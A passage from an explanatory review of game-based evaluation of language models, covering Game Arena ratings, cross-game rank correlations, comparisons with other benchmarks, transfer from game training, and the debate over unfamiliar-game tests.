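| Thinking of candidate moves | 12 | 4 |
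| Calculating what follows | 24 | 10 |
| Planning over a longer horizon | 17 | 8 |
| Weighing alternatives | 40 | 12 |
| Choosing a move | 63 | 19 |
| Explaining the choice | 9 | 6 |
| Reflecting on one's own reasoning | 10 | 3 |

A strong move doesn't by itself show planning. A model that plays whole games badly may still assess single positions well, but lose because it can't do so consistently for 40 moves.

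A model's explanation of its move may not describe how it chose the move, and only five of the 84 studies checked whether it did. Examining the model's internal activity gives more direct evidence. In Jenner and colleagues' study of Leela Chess Zero, a simple program could recover the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity.

Changing a game's details between attempts gives behavioural evidence of whether an agent has learned the underlying rule. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), agents played ten episodes of a game. In one version every episode was identical, and in the other the visible details changed while the rule stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini Flash models improved much more slowly when the details changed, while Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were less affected. Some of the slower learners kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed,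 because they had remembered which choice worked without learning why it worked.

### Ratings for 39 models in ten games

The broadest comparison of language models across games comes from Kaggle's Game Arena. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 147,015 matches between 39 models up to November 2026. In five of the ten games, both players can see the full game state: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. The other five are poker, Bargaining, Dark Hex, and the team games Word Association and Coin Game.

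The ratings rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player *i* a strength γ(i) and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = γ(i) / (γ(i) + γ(j)).

A model with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 in three matches out of four. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the results, counting a draw as half a win. Each match has a weight of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of matches in that game. Without these weights, poker's 29,932 matches would count more than three times as much as chess's 8,838. The final rating is 400 × log10 γ, shifted by a constant, so it reads like an Elo rating. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points and GPT-6 Luna is last with 78, which implies that Carbon would score about 88% against Luna. (Google, which runs the arena, makes the top two models.)

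The 95% intervals for the ratings are about 14 points wide on average, but they account only for luck in the matches. When Plomecka and colleagues retested eight models with an updated harness, the models' ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. Ratings for the 15 models whose set-up stayed the same changed by no more than 27 points.

Moving first can also affect a score. In Dark Hex, players try to connect two sides of a board and discover an opposing stone only when they try to place one on the same cell. The player who moved first won 61.6% of 2,424 Dark Hex games, equivalent to a lead of about 82 Elo points. The scheduler can keep such advantages out of the ratings by having each pair of models swap seats and replay the same starting conditions.

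### How far the rankings differ

Claude Opus 5 ranks 6th in checkers and 26th in chess, while GPT-5.6 Sol ranks 27th in checkers and 13th in chess. When the two played each other, Opus won all four checkers games and Sol won all eight chess games, although their overall ratings had been four points apart in the first release.

Spearman's rank correlation measures such differences across all the models. It is 1 if two games put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The published ratings give these values:

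| Games | Models in both | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row and Dots and Boxes | 39 | 0.70 |
| Chess and checkers | 39 | 0.66 |
| Chess and Bargaining | 39 | 0.62 |
| Chess and poker | 28 | 0.34 |

Gemini 4 Carbon, the overall leader, comes first in Four in a Row but last in Dots and Boxes. Without Carbon, the correlation between the two games would be 0.84. Carbon wrote about 46,000 tokens per turn in Dots and Boxes, more than in any other game, so a limit on time or length may explain its last place better than bad play does.

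The positive correlations suggest that the games have something in common. That could be strategic reasoning, but models that are better at following instructions and keeping track of long texts would also do better in every game. The correlation between chess and poker is low enough to be due to chance.

Plomecka and colleagues also tried to describe which skills each model has. They asked 15 researchers to rate how much each game demands of six skills, from 0 to 5:

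- search and planning
- tactical reasoning
- spatial reasoning
- reasoning under uncertainty
- social reasoning
- language

Raters skipped games they did not know, so only three rated Lines of Action and Coin Game. The raters agreed fairly well overall but poorly about Dark Hex.

The researchers build a model's profile by taking its margin over the other models in each game, multiplying it by the game's rating for each skill, and averaging over the games. Chess is rated 4.93 for planning and 0.13 for language, so a good result in chess adds about 38 times as much to a model's planning score as to its language score.

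The planning score therefore shows how well a model does in games that experts think require planning. A model that chose strong chess moves without looking ahead would still get credit for planning, which is the mistake Ciancarini and Pareschi warn against. The raters' judgements also don't predict the rankings especially well. The raters considered the demands of chess close to those of checkers and very different from those of Bargaining, yet the chess ranking matches the checkers and Bargaining rankings about equally well.

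### Comparisons with other tests

If games measure a general ability, models that do well in them should also do well elsewhere. *The Token Games* (2026), in which models set puzzles for each other, found a statistically significant correlation between winning these duels and scoring well on expert-written reasoning tests. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) compared results in two-player text games with nine existing tests, and the highest rank correlation with any of them was 0.66.

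*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared how five leading models ranked in dialogue games with how they ranked on four other tests. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of the ten model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Other test | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (people's preferences between answers) | 0.60 | 8 of 10 |
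| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.40 | 7 of 10 |
| HLE (very hard questions from many subjects) | 0.20 | 6 of 10 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) | 0.00 | 5 of 10 |

BrowseComp is the closest of these benchmarks to office work, and the game ranking did not predict how models ranked on it. But the sample is only five models. Two random rankings of five models would agree on at least eight of the ten pairs about 12% of the time, so even the best result in the table could be luck.

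Researchers can interpret almost any correlation between game results and established tests as support for their game. *The Token Games* treats agreement with those tests as a sign that its duels measure reasoning, while the other two studies treat disagreement as a sign that their games measure something new. Both interpretations can be right, but a noisy or irrelevant game would also produce a low correlation. To show that a game measures something new and useful, researchers would need to find an outcome that the game predicts and existing tests don't, such as how often a model completes a real assignment without help.

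Game results could correlate highly with ability outside the game just because newer and larger models tend to be better at most things. Comparing models of similar size and age would remove some of this effect.

### Training on games and testing elsewhere

Training experiments avoid that problem by comparing the same model before and after it practices games. If practice improves its results on other tasks, the games and those tasks must have something in common.

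Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 100 game tasks. It then correctly answered 63.48% of new problems in Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, outperforming the original model and versions trained on mathematics or code. Some of these puzzles are themselves games, so they are fairly similar to the training tasks. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports improvement on less similar tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on simple arcade games such as Snake improved on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, and on MMMU, which covers many academic subjects.

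*Stratagem* (2026) also reports gains in mathematics and programming, but notes that a reward for winning can't separate reasoning that transfers from tricks that work in only one game. It therefore adds a reward for abstract reasoning, so some of its gains may come from that reward rather than from the games. Most of these tests are exams, such as the six sets of mathematics problems and two sets of general questions that *SPIRAL* (2025) gives to models trained by self-play.

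Results are weaker when the new task also requires a series of actions. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and tested them on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (SciWorld). The table shows the effect of training for twice as long.

| Training steps | Gain in Sokoban | Household tasks | Shopping | Science |
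|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 35.7 points | 20.0% | 34.0% | 13.0% |
| 300 | 68.4 points | 17.5% | 36.9% | 9.7% |

The gain in Sokoban nearly doubled, while success fell slightly in two of the other settings and rose slightly in the third. Anyone who judged the agent by its Sokoban score alone would have thought it had become far more capable. As training material, however, Sokoban still ranked first or second among the sources on every task the agents had not practised.

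Skill often fails to carry over even from one game to another. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), an agent trained on small Sokoban boards with one box did better on larger boards with two boxes than one trained directly on those. But the study describes transfer from Sokoban to FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, as difficult. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one game, tested them on four, and found limited gains between games. Training on FrozenLake made a model worse at the number puzzle 2048. The study attributes the worst losses among its other tasks to training, which can teach a default strategy that is wrong in the new setting. Rule-altered games are designed to expose such strategies.

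Results from a single model may not generalise to other models either. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The gain from GlyphBench was observed in only one Qwen model, so the experiment needs to be repeated with others.

### Two readings of success in an unfamiliar game

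NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* argues that unfamiliar games are the best test of general ability. It describes a paper by Julian Togelius and colleagues, who argue that intelligence lies in adapting to new tasks and that games call on a very wide range of skills. Their standard is a system that learns any new game about as quickly as a skilled person, perhaps in tens of hours. A system that can't cope with a new game, where the rules are fixed and mistakes do little harm, is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world.

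The article also says that language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra has since done well on ARC-AGI-3, so this is no longer true of all such games. But doing well at those puzzles is still far from being able to learn any given video game.

The opposing view is that a game stops being unfamiliar once developers know its format and can train models on similar games. GlyphBench alone offers more than 360 tasks for training, and Opus 5's results on the Witness puzzles fit this view. Similarly, Togelius and colleagues describe programming as a kind of game with clear rules and quick feedback, and argue that AI systems have mastered it because they trained on it extensively.

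When ARC Prize published Astra's results, it said it was not claiming the model was AGI. Its definition of AGI covers any skill a person can acquire, and games in one format cannot test that. Failure is more informative, because a system that can't learn puzzles that ordinary people solve on their first attempt doesn't meet the definition, unless the harness caused the failure.

The two readings are partly compatible, because the same test can be good evidence of ability outside the game in its first month and poor evidence a year later. Evaluators could measure this change by keeping a second format secret and testing each new model on both. If scores rose only in the public format, developers had probably trained for it, but a rise in both would mean the models had learned something more general, even if by practising for the test.
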